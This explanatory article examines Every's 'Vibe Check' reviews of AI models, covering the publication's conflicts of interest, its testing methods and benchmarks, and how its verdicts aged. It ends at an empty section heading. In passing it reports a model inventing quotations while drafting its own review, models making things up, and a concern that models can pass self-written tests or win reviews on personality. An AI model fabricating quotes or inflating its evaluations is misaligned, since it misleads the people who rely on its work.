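# Vibe Check: the hands-on reviews of new AI models by Dan Shipper and Every

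## What is Vibe Check, and how independent is it?

Vibe Check is a column of hands-on reviews of new AI models and tools in Every, an online publication about AI. Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, and his colleagues use a new model for their own work, often before the public can get it, and publish a verdict on or near launch day. Every calls its launch-day reviews "day-zero" reviews. The reviewers judge whether people who write newsletters and build software would keep using the model once the novelty wore off, which the makers' announcements and test scores mostly leave open. Every depends on the companies it reviews, both for early access and for the models inside its own products, so its independence needs checking.

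### Every and its business

Shipper founded Every in 2020 with Nathan Baschez as a bundle of business newsletters. By the summer of 2026, when the technology journalist Casey Newton interviewed Shipper for Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, Every had become part publication and part software studio. It publishes a daily newsletter, Shipper's column and podcast, and the model reviews. It also makes four apps: Cora for email, Sparkle for organizing files, Spiral for writing, and Monologue for turning speech into text. One subscription at $20 a month covers everything. Shipper told Newton that AI writes essentially all of the company's code. The staff still grew from about 15 to around 30 in a year.

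Every had grown to about 35 staff by November 2026, with nearly 10,000 paying subscribers and around 130,000 free ones, according to *AI media company Every raises $17.5M to help teams become AI-native* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also sells consulting to large companies.

Most of the reviewers have other jobs at Every. Naveen Naidu works on Monologue, Austin Tedesco runs growth, Mike Taylor heads technical consulting and Arielle Shipper heads operations. When Naidu reports that a model fixed a bug, the bug was in a product that people pay for. This is a strength of the column, but it also complicates its independence, because the same products make Every a customer of the companies whose models it reviews.

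### From one reviewer to a team

The earliest entry in the index of Every's *Vibe Check* column is dated December 9, 2024, and covers Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model. Over the next year, the column covered web browsers, coding tools and an OpenAI developer conference, as well as AI models.

Although Vibe Check is associated with Dan Shipper, his staff often do the reviewing. Shipper alone wrote Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) of OpenAI's o3, published on April 16, describing in the first person what he did with the model in a week. By mid-2026, Katie Parrott, a staff writer, was collecting the experiences of several colleagues, each of whom gave a short personal verdict in a section called the Reach Test. Parrott's *Vibe Check* (2026) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on July 8, included verdicts from nine people. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) of Anthropic's Sonnet 5, published on July 2, had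 five testers, and Shipper was not among them.

Every reserves part of many reviews for paying subscribers, and where it places the paywall affects what other readers conclude. The free part of the o3 review contains the praise and several examples, but only subscribers can read about the model's limitations and Shipper's final verdict. In the Sonnet 5 review, the testers' mostly unhappy verdicts are free to read, while the detailed sections on coding and writing are for subscribers.

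### Terms and model names

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A coding app, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the program through which a model works on code. Reviewers can judge the app separately from the model, and may like one and dislike the other.

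Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and their makers charge developers by the token. An effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on a task. More effort usually means more tokens, which makes the answer slower and more expensive. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models by having them draw pelicans on bicycles, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels, from low to max. Comparing two models at different settings can easily mislead.

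Anthropic's models all carry the name Claude and come in sizes: Haiku is small and cheap, Sonnet sits in the middle, and Opus is larger. OpenAI adopted a similar ladder with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Parrott matched the two ranges by price, in dollars per million tokens:

| Position | Anthropic | Input / output | OpenAI | Input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 |
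| Middle | Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (at first $2 / $10) | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 |
| Upper | Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 |

Anthropic's Fable ranks above Opus. Fable 5.1 costs $10 for input and $50 for output, according to Every's review. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6 Astra. Google's leading language models are called Gemini, followed by a name such as Pro, Flash or Carbon. Older OpenAI names, such as o3, don't follow a ranking.

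### Early access

The makers decide who gets a model early and for how long. Shipper had about a week with o3, as did the team with Fable 5.1. The team had Sol for roughly a month, until they lost access at the end of June 2026 while the model went through government review. Shipper said that going back to other models felt like returning to the Stone Age, which shows how much a reviewer can come to want the model under review.

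A week is short for a test that spans coding, writing and office work, and models sometimes launch close together. Kate Lee, Every's editor in chief, wrote in *A Split Verdict on Fable vs Astra* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out on the Tuesday and Thursday of the same week in September 2026. The published Fable 5.1 review shows signs of haste. It has "TK", journalists' placeholder for a fact still to come, where the number of writing tasks should be. It also lists the model's price near the top but later states that Anthropic had not yet shared one. Neither error changes the verdict, but the small facts in a day-zero review are best treated as provisional.

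Every discloses its early access to readers. The Sol review ends with a disclosure that OpenAI provided early access and "had no input on this review", and the Fable 5.1 review has an equivalent statement about Anthropic. Shipper makes his own disclosure near the top of the o3 review, where he admits that trying models early gets awkward when they turn out to be bad.

Every gives companies feedback on their models before launch, so it does not review them at arm's length. Shipper told Platformer that the companies ask Every what it thinks before anything is published, because they want to fix faults and would rather hear about them from Every than from a crowd of users. He also said the conversation occasionally gets heated, with someone at a company unable to see how Every could feel that way. He did not say whether those arguments happen before or after publication, which is the most important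 detail. The "no input" disclosure can still be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company can hear an opinion and dispute it without changing the text of the review.

### Sponsors and investors

The o3 review carried advertising from Codeium for its coding tool Windsurf. A few paragraphs from the advertisement, Shipper writes that he still uses an Anthropic model for coding in Windsurf. Every labelled the advertisement and named the sponsor, and Codeium did not make the model under review. Still, a stricter publication would flag the sponsorship beside Shipper's favourable mention of Windsurf.

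Every has raised outside money three times:

- An early round of $700,000 came from the investment firm Bedrock and others, according to The Information.
- In May 2025 came $2 million, as announced by Shipper (2025), in *So, We Raised Some Money*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the firm StartingLine led that round together, and Will England of Walleye Capital joined. Every could draw the money when it needed it instead of taking it all at once.
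- In November 2026 IA Ventures led a round of $17.5 million, which valued the company at $110 million, a figure that Garfinkle (2026), in *Every raises $17.5 million at $110 million valuation*, reported for Fortune. Betaworks and Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, also invested.

Two of these backers have clear ties to OpenAI. Hoffman was an early investor in the company and sat on its board until March 2023, when he resigned over potential conflicts with his other AI interests (GeekWire, 2026). He also co-founded the AI startup Inflection and in 2017 joined the board of Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor. In June 2026 he told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election. Bedrock's page on its founder, *Geoff Lewis*, lists OpenAI first among the firm's core investments.

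These ties probably shouldn't worry a reader much. The sums from Hoffman's round and Bedrock's were small. According to Stanciuc, Shipper says he keeps full control of the company, and the IA Ventures partner behind the latest deal is a close friend of his. Nothing suggests that an investor has ever influenced a review. The weakness is in disclosure. The statements at the end of the Sol and Fable 5.1 reviews mention only early access. The Sol review discloses that OpenAI gave Every access to the model, but not that investors in OpenAI have also invested in Every. Newton, by comparison, opens the Platformer interview by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

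Every may have another tie to the companies whose models it reviews. Good Start Labs, which grew out of Every, planned to sell training data to the makers of frontier models, according to TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper spins out Good Start Labs from Every* (2025). This is thin evidence, since the source is a summary of an interview. But if Every still owns part of Good Start Labs, it stands to gain when those companies become customers.

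### Shipper's defence, and the record

Newton asked Shipper how the Sonnet 5 review, whose headline says the model "impresses no one", had affected Every's relationship with Anthropic. Shipper conceded that nobody wants to be mean to friends, and that he has many acquaintances at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the companies would surely prefer not to see such a headline, but they know that if Every notices a fault, many users will too.

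His other argument is commercial. Model makers keep adding features that compete with Every's software, but he says they cannot replace Every as a judge because "no one trusts a model company to tell you where they objectively sit". He compares them to oven makers, who can build a fine oven without knowing how to make a soufflé.

This second argument shows that the world needs an outside judge, but not that Every is a good one. It does point to a motive for honesty, because subscribers can try a model themselves within hours of the review and would soon leave if the column flattered bad models. The motive is weaker for faults that take weeks to surface, since few readers will go back to the review and compare.

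The published record supports Shipper better than his arguments do. Every has published unenthusiastic coverage of several companies, including the one its investors have backed. In June 2025 it called OpenAI's o3-pro a "last resort", and that October it asked where the vision was at OpenAI's developer conference. The column's index, Every's *Vibe Check*, also lists a July 2025 headline contrasting the exam results of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with its real-world performance, and a December 2025 headline calling OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an incremental upgrade. In late 2026 Every introduced its review of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by complaining that the work its staff most wanted help with still demanded more judgment and follow-through.

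More tellingly, Anthropic gave Every pre-launch access to Fable 5.1, a much more important model, two months after Every's harsh review of Sonnet 5. One harsh review evidently did not end Every's early access, which counts against the crudest worry, that access is a reward for praise. Shipper's remark about friends suggests that he does feel a subtler pressure to soften a phrase or lead with the good news, which would not show up in a list of headlines.

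### Models that draft their own reviews

OpenAI had no input on the review of Sol, but Parrott relied heavily on Sol to write it. She used the model to study the style of past Vibe Checks, find supporting details in the staff's Slack messages, and produce 24 drafts in six to eight hours of focused work. She directed each revision. The team went further with GPT-6 Astra. Parrott told subscribers in *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* that the model wrote the first draft of its own review in a single attempt, and that Shipper mistook it for her work. Her announcement doesn't make clear how much of that draft was published.

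Shipper defends the practice by comparing it to editing. He told Platformer that a writer who accepts an editor's change didn't type those words either, and that what matters is whether the thoughts belong to the person whose name is on the piece. He treats long informational guides differently. Every often lets AI write whole passages of them and credits it as a co-writer. He also said that these distinctions are provisional. A Vibe Check doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it carries a person's name and opinions but also contains much routine product information.

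The analogy is imperfect because an editor is not normally the subject of the article. When a model drafts its own review, the draft determines which faults come first and how strongly they are worded, and a tired writer on a deadline may leave both unchanged. The safeguard seems to have worked in the Sol review, which reports that Sol came last of six models on Every's own writing test. Quotations are the more practical danger. Taylor asked Fable 5.1 to write a Vibe Check with eight to 12 exact quotes from the team, and it returned 43, several of which appeared nowhere in the material he had supplied. Every caught the problem and published it as a finding. The Reach Test consists almost entirely of quotes from colleagues, so they are best placed to catch any future misquotations.

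## How do the reviewers judge a model?

Every's reviewers judge a model by using it at work and by running it on tests that Every devised. The test results usually match their experience, but in July 2026 most of the team preferred GPT-5.6 Sol for daily work even though it did poorly on both of Every's main tests.

### A week of ordinary work

Every's review of Fable 5.1 shows the procedure most clearly. The team used the model for about a week, and five people gave verdicts. Seven people had tested Fable 5 in June, and nine gave verdicts on Sol. The team used Fable 5.1 for much of the work they had to do anyway. Shipper moved all his coding to it, and Marcus Moretti ran it inside Every's Slack assistant. Other jobs were closer to set exercises. Mike Taylor gave it 12 consulting tasks, including a slide deck and a role-played interview, and the engineer Kieran Klaassen asked it to rebuild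 Proof, Every's document editor, from a single prompt. Klaassen had given Fable 5 and Sol the same job, so he could compare the results.

Every also checks the maker's claims one at a time. The testers agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5.1 wrote more clearly than its predecessor, though it often ran past the requested length. Anthropic also estimated that typical bills would be about 25% lower than with Fable 5. In the Slack assistant, Fable 5.1 used less than half as many tokens as Opus 5, but Every admits that it did not measure the savings against Fable 5. It also did not run the safety tests behind Anthropic's claim that the model keeps to its boundaries better. Checking claims separately is one of the column's best habits, because readers can tell which ones the testers confirmed and which they only passed on.

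The review covers coding, writing, office work and behaviour as an agent, then ends with advice on which jobs to give the model. The advice usually follows from something that went wrong. Fable 5.1 returned 1,288 words when Taylor had set a limit of 1,000, and eight themes when he had asked for three to six. So Every recommends Opus 5 for briefs with hard limits. Opus 5 stayed within all the limits on the same tasks, though it timed out twice.

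### The Reach Test

In the Reach Test, each tester writes a few sentences on whether they now reach for the model and picks one of four ratings:

- Paradigm shift, marked with a gold medal
- Psyched about this release
- It's okay, but I wouldn't use it every day
- Trash release

Every's *Vibe Check GPT-5*, from August 2025, used the original form of the test, in which Shipper gave a verdict for each type of job. He answered yes for everyday questions, writing, and programming step by step with the model. He answered no for editing, because GPT-5 could not reliably tell good prose from bad, and for handing over large coding jobs. Later reviews sort the verdicts by person, so readers have to find the tester whose job is most like their own.

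The testers don't apply the ratings in the same way. Shipper gave Fable 5.1 a gold medal partly because Anthropic had been doing so badly before it. Taylor said the model hadn't really failed at anything he tried, but he withheld the gold because he expected Anthropic to do better. (The review's conclusion says instead that he was waiting for a lower price.) A gold medal therefore reflects surprise as well as quality, so it is unwise to compare medals from different months.

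Wanting to use a model is also a lower bar than trusting it with a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Reviewers could have praised the same models highly in a Reach Test without contradicting that result.

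### The early informal tests

The GPT-5 review also includes home-made tests that vary in seriousness. Several are one-shot tests, in which the model gets one prompt and no corrections. Klaassen asked for a 3D game about managing a natural ecosystem, in the style of RollerCoaster Tycoon. GPT-5's version ran with few mistakes, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o3 had struggled, but Klaassen found it boring and preferred Opus 4.1's.

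Alex Duffy, then Every's head of AI training, entered GPT-5 in AI Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which a language model plays each country. An early variant of GPT-5 that did very little reasoning played France and finished near the bottom with a neutral prompt. When Duffy told it to be aggressive, it rose to second place, and the share of its moves that kept units in place fell from 49% to 9%. The version OpenAI released publicly reasoned more and did worse. These results show how much a prompt can change a model's ranking, and that a model tested through early access may differ from the one readers get.

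Danny Aziz, who ran Every's writing app, tested GPT-5 with a puzzle from a business card that a sushi restaurant had given him. The puzzle consists of nine sets of numbers and the words "Et tu, Brute?" GPT-5 solved it in 70 seconds. The only other models that had solved it were o3, in eight minutes, and o3 Pro, in 19. This is a neat test with a definite answer, but a single puzzle is little evidence of how good a model is.

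Aziz's other test was the best designed. He gave GPT-5 and Opus 4 the same writing prompts and asked colleagues to vote on the results without telling them which model had written what. Opus 4 won. Yet in the Reach Test of the same review, Shipper says the team turns to GPT-5 first for polishing a sentence or drafting a paragraph. The tasks may have differed, and a model that writes slightly worse may still be quicker to work with. Still, a year before Sol, the team's blind votes already differed from its reported choice at work.

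### The Senior Engineer benchmark

By the summer of 2026 Every had a more formal coding test, which came out of problems with its own program, Proof. After Proof launched, users created more than 4,000 documents, but repeated crashes then kept them from important work. Several parts of the program, including the database, the live editing session and the repair routines, could each change what counted as the true text of a document, which led to duplicated and inconsistent documents. Human senior engineers rewrote the system, and Every turned the job into a benchmark.

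Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gives each model a copy of Proof's code frozen on March 17, 2026. The model may not search the web or look at later versions, where it could find the human solution. The opening prompt reads like a dictated complaint. It calls the code "vibecoded slop", meaning code someone got from an AI without much checking, and asks how the model would structure the system if it started again. It also asks for a plan and for the invariants, the rules that must hold throughout the program. Further instructions then push the model to carry out its plan.

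A strong answer picks one part of the program as the sole authority on a document's text, sends every edit through it, and deletes the machinery that competes with it. Graders award up to 100 points across six dimensions:

| Dimension | Maximum | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear central rule and a good plan | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| A simpler, smaller system | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
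| All edits go through the same route | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No unfinished parts or rival authorities | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Proof that it works and that old faults stay fixed | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Edits survive restarts and clean-ups | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Two human rewrites scored 89 and 96. When a model passes tests it wrote for itself, the reviewers count that only as supporting evidence. This is sensible because such tests can easily skip the parts that fail.

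The totals deserve more weight than the six scores above them, because Every reconstructed those scores from the evidence on file and made them add up to the official totals. It did not publish the graders' original worksheets for the models.

### Which comparisons survive

Every openly states the benchmark's limits, which are large. Each total comes from one selected run, so nobody can tell how much a second attempt would have differed. Fable 5 ran at maximum effort, while the other three models ran one step lower, at extra-high. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, so its 16.5 points for planning are a poor measure of its own ability to plan.

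The models also received different follow-up instructions, which may have mattered more than the effort setting. The operator told Fable 5 to run the verification suites and then audit every rule it had named against the code and tests. That instruction closely matches the 25-point dimension for proving that the system works, where Fable 5 earned 24. The operator told GPT-5.5, which earned 7, to re-check what it had actually connected and continue. The difference in instructions probably explains some of that gap.

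Two AI graders, one running on Opus and one on Codex, marked Opus 4.7's work. They gave it 29 and 38, and Every published the average. Since the graders differed by nine points on the same code, smaller gaps between models' scores mean little.

The half-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is therefore a tie, and the two models weren't both working alone. The scores also don't establish that Fable 5 matched a senior engineer. Its 91 falls between the two human results, but Every used those results to calibrate the scale, and a few points either way would change the conclusion. Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World* is suitably cautious, describing the score as "near the range" of the human engineers.

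Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much more reliable. At 28 points, it is about three times the disagreement between the graders, and Fable 5 also did better in outside tests. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came first on the data company's own software benchmark. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, ran each of its tasks three times and gave Fable 5 90% and Opus 4.8 79%. The ranking looks solid, but Fable 5's extra effort and better-aimed instructions may have widened the gap on Every's test. Opus 4.8's 29.5-point lead over Opus 4.7 is also too large for grader disagreement alone to explain, though it too comes from one run of each model.

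The page with these results was last updated on June 9, 2026. It covers only version 1.0, and no later version seems to have appeared. The July review of Sol gives Fable a score of 90 instead of 91 and doesn't explain the change. One point hardly matters, but Every's rules tie each score to a particular run so that results can't change unnoticed. The September review of Fable 5.1 has no Senior Engineer score. Fable 5 was already level with the human references, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

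### Sol and the low scores

Sol scored 56 on the Senior Engineer benchmark, below both Fable and GPT-5.5, the model it was meant to improve on. It produced a complete rewrite but added about 12,900 lines of code spread over four cooperating processes. *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Our Favorite Model to Collaborate With* (Parrott, 2026) reports that Shipper's final review attributed almost all of the gap with Fable to the two dimensions that cover simplicity and leftover machinery. Those dimensions are worth 42 points, and Fable 5 had earned 37 of them in June. If Shipper is right, Sol got very few points in these dimensions and came close to Fable on everything else.

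The writing bench sets a model editorial tasks and compares the results with what Every's writers and editors published. Sol came last of six. One task is to write the introduction to Shipper's essay "After Automation" from a packet of sources. Sol identified the essay's opening paradox, that Every had automated a great deal and had more work than ever, but then drifted into a familiar argument about rising ambition and left out the names and reporting in the packet. Its work was the least similar to the published pieces and the hardest to read. The bench measures readability with Flesch-Kincaid, which estimates a school grade from sentence length and syllables per word. Sol's sentences were fairly short, so its poor readability score came from its long, abstract words.

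Similarity to a published text is a questionable measure of quality, because a better introduction that took a different approach would also score badly. But it suits Every's purpose, which is to find out whether a model makes the choices its editors would make.

Parrott nevertheless reports that the team overwhelmingly preferred Sol to Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for daily writing. She says this is because both benchmarks test delegating, where a person hands over a whole job and judges the result, while the team spends most of its days collaborating, where a person steers the model step by step. Sol was fast enough that a bad direction wasted minutes instead of half an hour, and it made good use of style guides and earlier drafts. Austin Tedesco called it "a whatever writer" without guidance, but with templates and company background it wrote marketing emails he could send after light edits.

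The best evidence for this explanation comes from a spreadsheet job. Arielle Shipper gave GPT-5.5, Sol and Fable the same prompt to find an email, combine its 46 attached data files with an existing spreadsheet, and analyse the result. GPT-5.5 asked where the email was, although she had named the sender, and its first attempt was unusable. Fable asked her to move files and settle several small matters first. Sol read the files, found information missing and asked seven questions, each with a recommended answer that she could approve or correct. Those questions would earn no credit on a benchmark that scores only the finished product. Later, though, she caught Sol in a serious calculation error on a different job, and in her verdict her enthusiasm depends on rebuilding her trust in it.

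The explanation is convincing for writing and office work, but Every's claim that the score of 56 "undersells" Sol as a coder is harder to accept. The team blames the benchmark's penalty for overcomplicated work, but overcomplication is what broke Proof, and Every wrote the rubric to catch it. If testers can explain away low scores for models they like, the benchmark can never count against those models.

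Two things support the team's judgement. Nearly all the testers still ranked Fable above Sol for the hardest work, and the engineer Andrey Galko preferred Fable, and sometimes Opus, for coding in general. On the test by Ruby on Rails, Sol scored 84%, ahead of Opus 4.8 and six points behind Fable 5, which is much closer to the team's impression than to Every's own score.

### Can a pleasant model pass for a clever one?

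Thane Ruthenis raised a general objection to judging models this way in *A Bear Case* (March 2025), an essay sceptical about the pace of AI progress. He argued that a maker can easily game "vibe checks" of intelligence by giving a model a better personality, and guessed that this was most of the reason people loved Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5.1. In a passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, Ruthenis described experiencing a similar effect himself. Summaries from Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports, at first struck him as dense and intelligent, but then he found that most of the content was poor, and the effect wore off.

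A day-zero review is poorly suited to catching this, since a week may be too short for the charm to fade. A model's manner clearly affects the ratings. One of Shipper's reasons for giving Fable 5.1 a gold medal is that it "actually speaks like a regular person". This is fair within limits, because the Reach Test is about what people want to use, and an irritating model is harder to work with. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, mostly technical, about how they try out models. Of these, 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. Respondents most often thought benchmarks missed how well a model fits a person's workflow and style.

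The same researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit imaginary users and had AI judges pick the better answer from each user's point of view. In one pairing, GPT-5.1's win rate with a beginner rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalized ones. Rewording the problems without personalizing them raised it only to 6%. People with different jobs can therefore reasonably prefer different models. But a tester's enjoyment of a model doesn't show that its work is more accurate or that it saves more time.

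People are poor judges of the time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Like Every's testers, these programmers were experts judging their own work.

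The slowdown itself is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects whose code they already knew. In February, METR (2026) reported that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither result was statistically clear, and both probably understated the benefit, because many programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI on half their tasks. By November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people randomly received either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

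The doubt about self-reports has held up better. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. Naveen Naidu's report that Fable and Sol helped him build a whole web app in a day is the same kind of evidence. The app exists, but nobody knows how long it would have taken him with another model.

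Every's methods partly guard against reviewers' biases. A blind vote like Aziz's keeps loyalty to a company from affecting the result, as did Shipper's accidentally mistaking GPT-6 Astra's draft for Parrott's. But a pleasant style can still win a blind vote. Outcomes are better protection, because a model's personality can't make a bug fix work. Sol, for example, fixed a bug in Monologue that GPT-5.5 had failed to fix several times.

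The testers can also recommend a model they dislike. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an unusually large number of people strongly dislike talking to Opus 5. Every's team didn't much enjoy it either, but still recommended it over the friendlier Fable 5.1 for their automated editing and for jobs involving many tools.

It also helps that the testers are named and have different jobs, because readers can see who disagrees and why. Galko complained that Codex hid too much of what Sol was doing, a fault that matters more to an engineer than to someone drafting emails. But the nine verdicts aren't independent, because the testers work for one company, share a Slack workspace and a chief executive, and talk to each other during testing. Every's review of Fable 5.1 quotes Shipper's first message to the team about the model: "I can actually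 understand what it's saying." Clearer language then became one of the main points in the published verdict.

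## What were the main verdicts, and did they hold up?

Every's verdicts have mostly gone out of date as better models arrived, rather than proving mistaken. Outside evidence supports much of what the reviewers said about each model's strengths and faults, but in 2026 no model stayed Every's favourite for coding much longer than four months.

The table condenses the main verdicts from Every's dated index, its later list of reviews and the reviews themselves.

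| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | Grok 4 | Excellent exam results, less useful in practice |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Good for daily use, too cautious for large coding jobs |
| November 19, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Fast and reliable, but overreaches and isn't a top writer |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Best coding model so far, with maddening habits |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI is back in the coding race |
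| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Best coding model in the world, too much for most people |
| July 2, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Competent, but there is always a better alternative |
| July 8, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Easy to steer, though Fable gets the whole jobs |
| July 24, 2026 | Opus 5 | Brilliant in flashes, frustrating in practice |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Strongest coding model so far, and pleasant to use |
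| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Worth the fuss, but Fable stays |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Efficient on bounded tasks, short on judgment |

Every tested some models for much longer than others before giving a verdict. It had access to GPT-5 for weeks. Google also gave the team early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but the preview build didn't quite work for them, so Every waited for the public release and published its review after 24 hours of use.

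### The best coding model

About ten weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, Every called its successor, Opus 4.6, the best coding model it had tested. It gave that title to Fable 5 four months later and to Fable 5.1 on September 1. By early November, it wrote that Fable 5.2 had raised the bar again. Opus 4.5 seems to have made the strongest impression. In September, Every was still asking whether Fable 5.1 was "a 4.5 moment", meaning a release that shows a whole new group of people what AI can do.

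Every's verdicts on which model was best were less clear-cut than the headlines suggest. On the day it named Opus 4.6 the best, Every also published a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex called "The Great Convergence". A month later, GPT-5.4 won all of the team's planning tests and ran about twice as fast as Opus. Every later announced that Opus 4.8 topped the Senior Engineer benchmark, though it was effectively tied with GPT-5.5.

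In 2026, Every gave the title only to Anthropic models. Someone who ignored the reviews and used Anthropic's best available model would have had Every's favourite coding model for most of the year. The specific model named in a headline was out of date within months, but Every's broader preference for Anthropic on big coding jobs lasted much longer and goes back at least to the GPT-5 review.

### GPT-5 and Shipper's bet

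In Every's *GPT-5*, Shipper said no to handing the model large coding jobs, and he blamed both the model and the apps. GPT-5 was more cautious than Opus 4.1 and stopped too often, and the apps, Cursor and the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, were built for a programmer working alongside the model. Klaassen said GPT-5 suited the way people had worked with AI in 2024. Parrott, who isn't a trained programmer, kept having to press "Continue" every few seconds.

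Shipper added, "I bet this will change." He was soon proved right about how long the model could work. Thirty-nine days after the review, on September 15, Every reported that GPT-5 Codex, a version for programming, could work for 35 minutes at a stretch if the user asked nicely. In February 2026 Every wrote that GPT-5.3 Codex had the autonomy the team had wanted, and that OpenAI's new Codex app was gaining ground on Claude Code. By March even Klaassen, whom Shipper and Parrott described as the resident Claude Code loyalist, was using GPT-5.4 daily.

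The ranking changed much less. When Sol came out in July 2026, Every still gave Fable the assignments it wanted to hand off completely. OpenAI had fixed the fault Shipper described, but Anthropic had improved its models too. One of Klaassen's complaints also kept recurring in new forms. In 2025 he objected that GPT-5 did what he told it to and never strayed, and six months later Every complained that GPT-5.3 Codex did what users said instead of what they meant. Shipper's original "no" was right when he gave it. It was out of date as a description of OpenAI's models within about six months, but a year later it was still close to Every's view on whose model to trust with a whole job.

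Shipper's praise for ChatGPT's automatic model switching held up worse. OpenAI had replaced the list of models with a system that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower, reasoning model. Shipper compared this to Apple's approach and said it worked. Many users disagreed, and protested most about losing the older GPT-4o. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and added a menu for choosing between faster and slower modes of GPT-5.

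The review already contained a reason for doubt. Shipper found that the fast model often made things up when the switch should have chosen the reasoning model. When he photographed a passage from a novel and asked what was happening, it sometimes invented an answer, but got it right once he told it to think longer. He could have concluded that people needed a manual control. He was less able to foresee how attached people were to GPT-4o, because his panel was made up of his mother, who gave GPT-5 a gold medal, and colleagues who used several models for work.

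Still, the wish for a model that chooses for itself persisted. In a review of Fable 5.1 a year later, Klaassen said he wished the model would set its effort level automatically instead of having users choose one.

### Was Fable 5 overpowered?

Every called Fable 5 the best coding model in the world, and outside benchmarks from Mercor and Ruby on Rails support that verdict. The engineer Addy Osmani called it the most capable model he had used for real work. It found a bug in video-call software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed, and worked out the special cases of a mathematical routine without being told about them. Osmani's main complaint was about the safeguards, which he expected to improve.

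There was much less evidence for the other half of the verdict, that Fable 5 was "overpowered for everyone else". Every ranks people on an eight-level scale of AI adoption and found that testers at levels seven and eight thought the model transformed their hardest work, while those at lower levels struggled to find a use for it. But only seven people tested it, all at a company where AI writes nearly all the code, so their experience is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to everyone else.

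The public had little chance to settle the question. Willison noted at launch that Anthropic would include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until June 22 and then charge extra. On June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Harvey (2026) reported in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that it returned on July 1 with new guardrails and limited access. Fable 5 also cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. Low use that summer could therefore mean that people found it too powerful, too expensive or unavailable, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

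Fable 5.1 was a better test of whether Fable 5 was "overpowered" for ordinary users, because it was more powerful and had the same list price. If power had been the problem, 5.1 should have suited them even less. Instead, Klaassen called it "Fable for everyone", and Parrott moved her writing to it two months after deciding that Fable wasn't for her. The reviewers attributed the change to 5.1 being faster, using clearer language and arguing less. Fable 5's problem was not too much power but that it was slow, used a lot of tokens and was hard to understand. Every's June review had already mentioned the slowness and token use.

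Some evidence also comes from how people used the models. After Shipper got Fable 5.1, his copy of Claude Code made roughly five times as many requests a day. This is stronger evidence than a medal, though a model that works in the background for hours will make many requests by itself.

### Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

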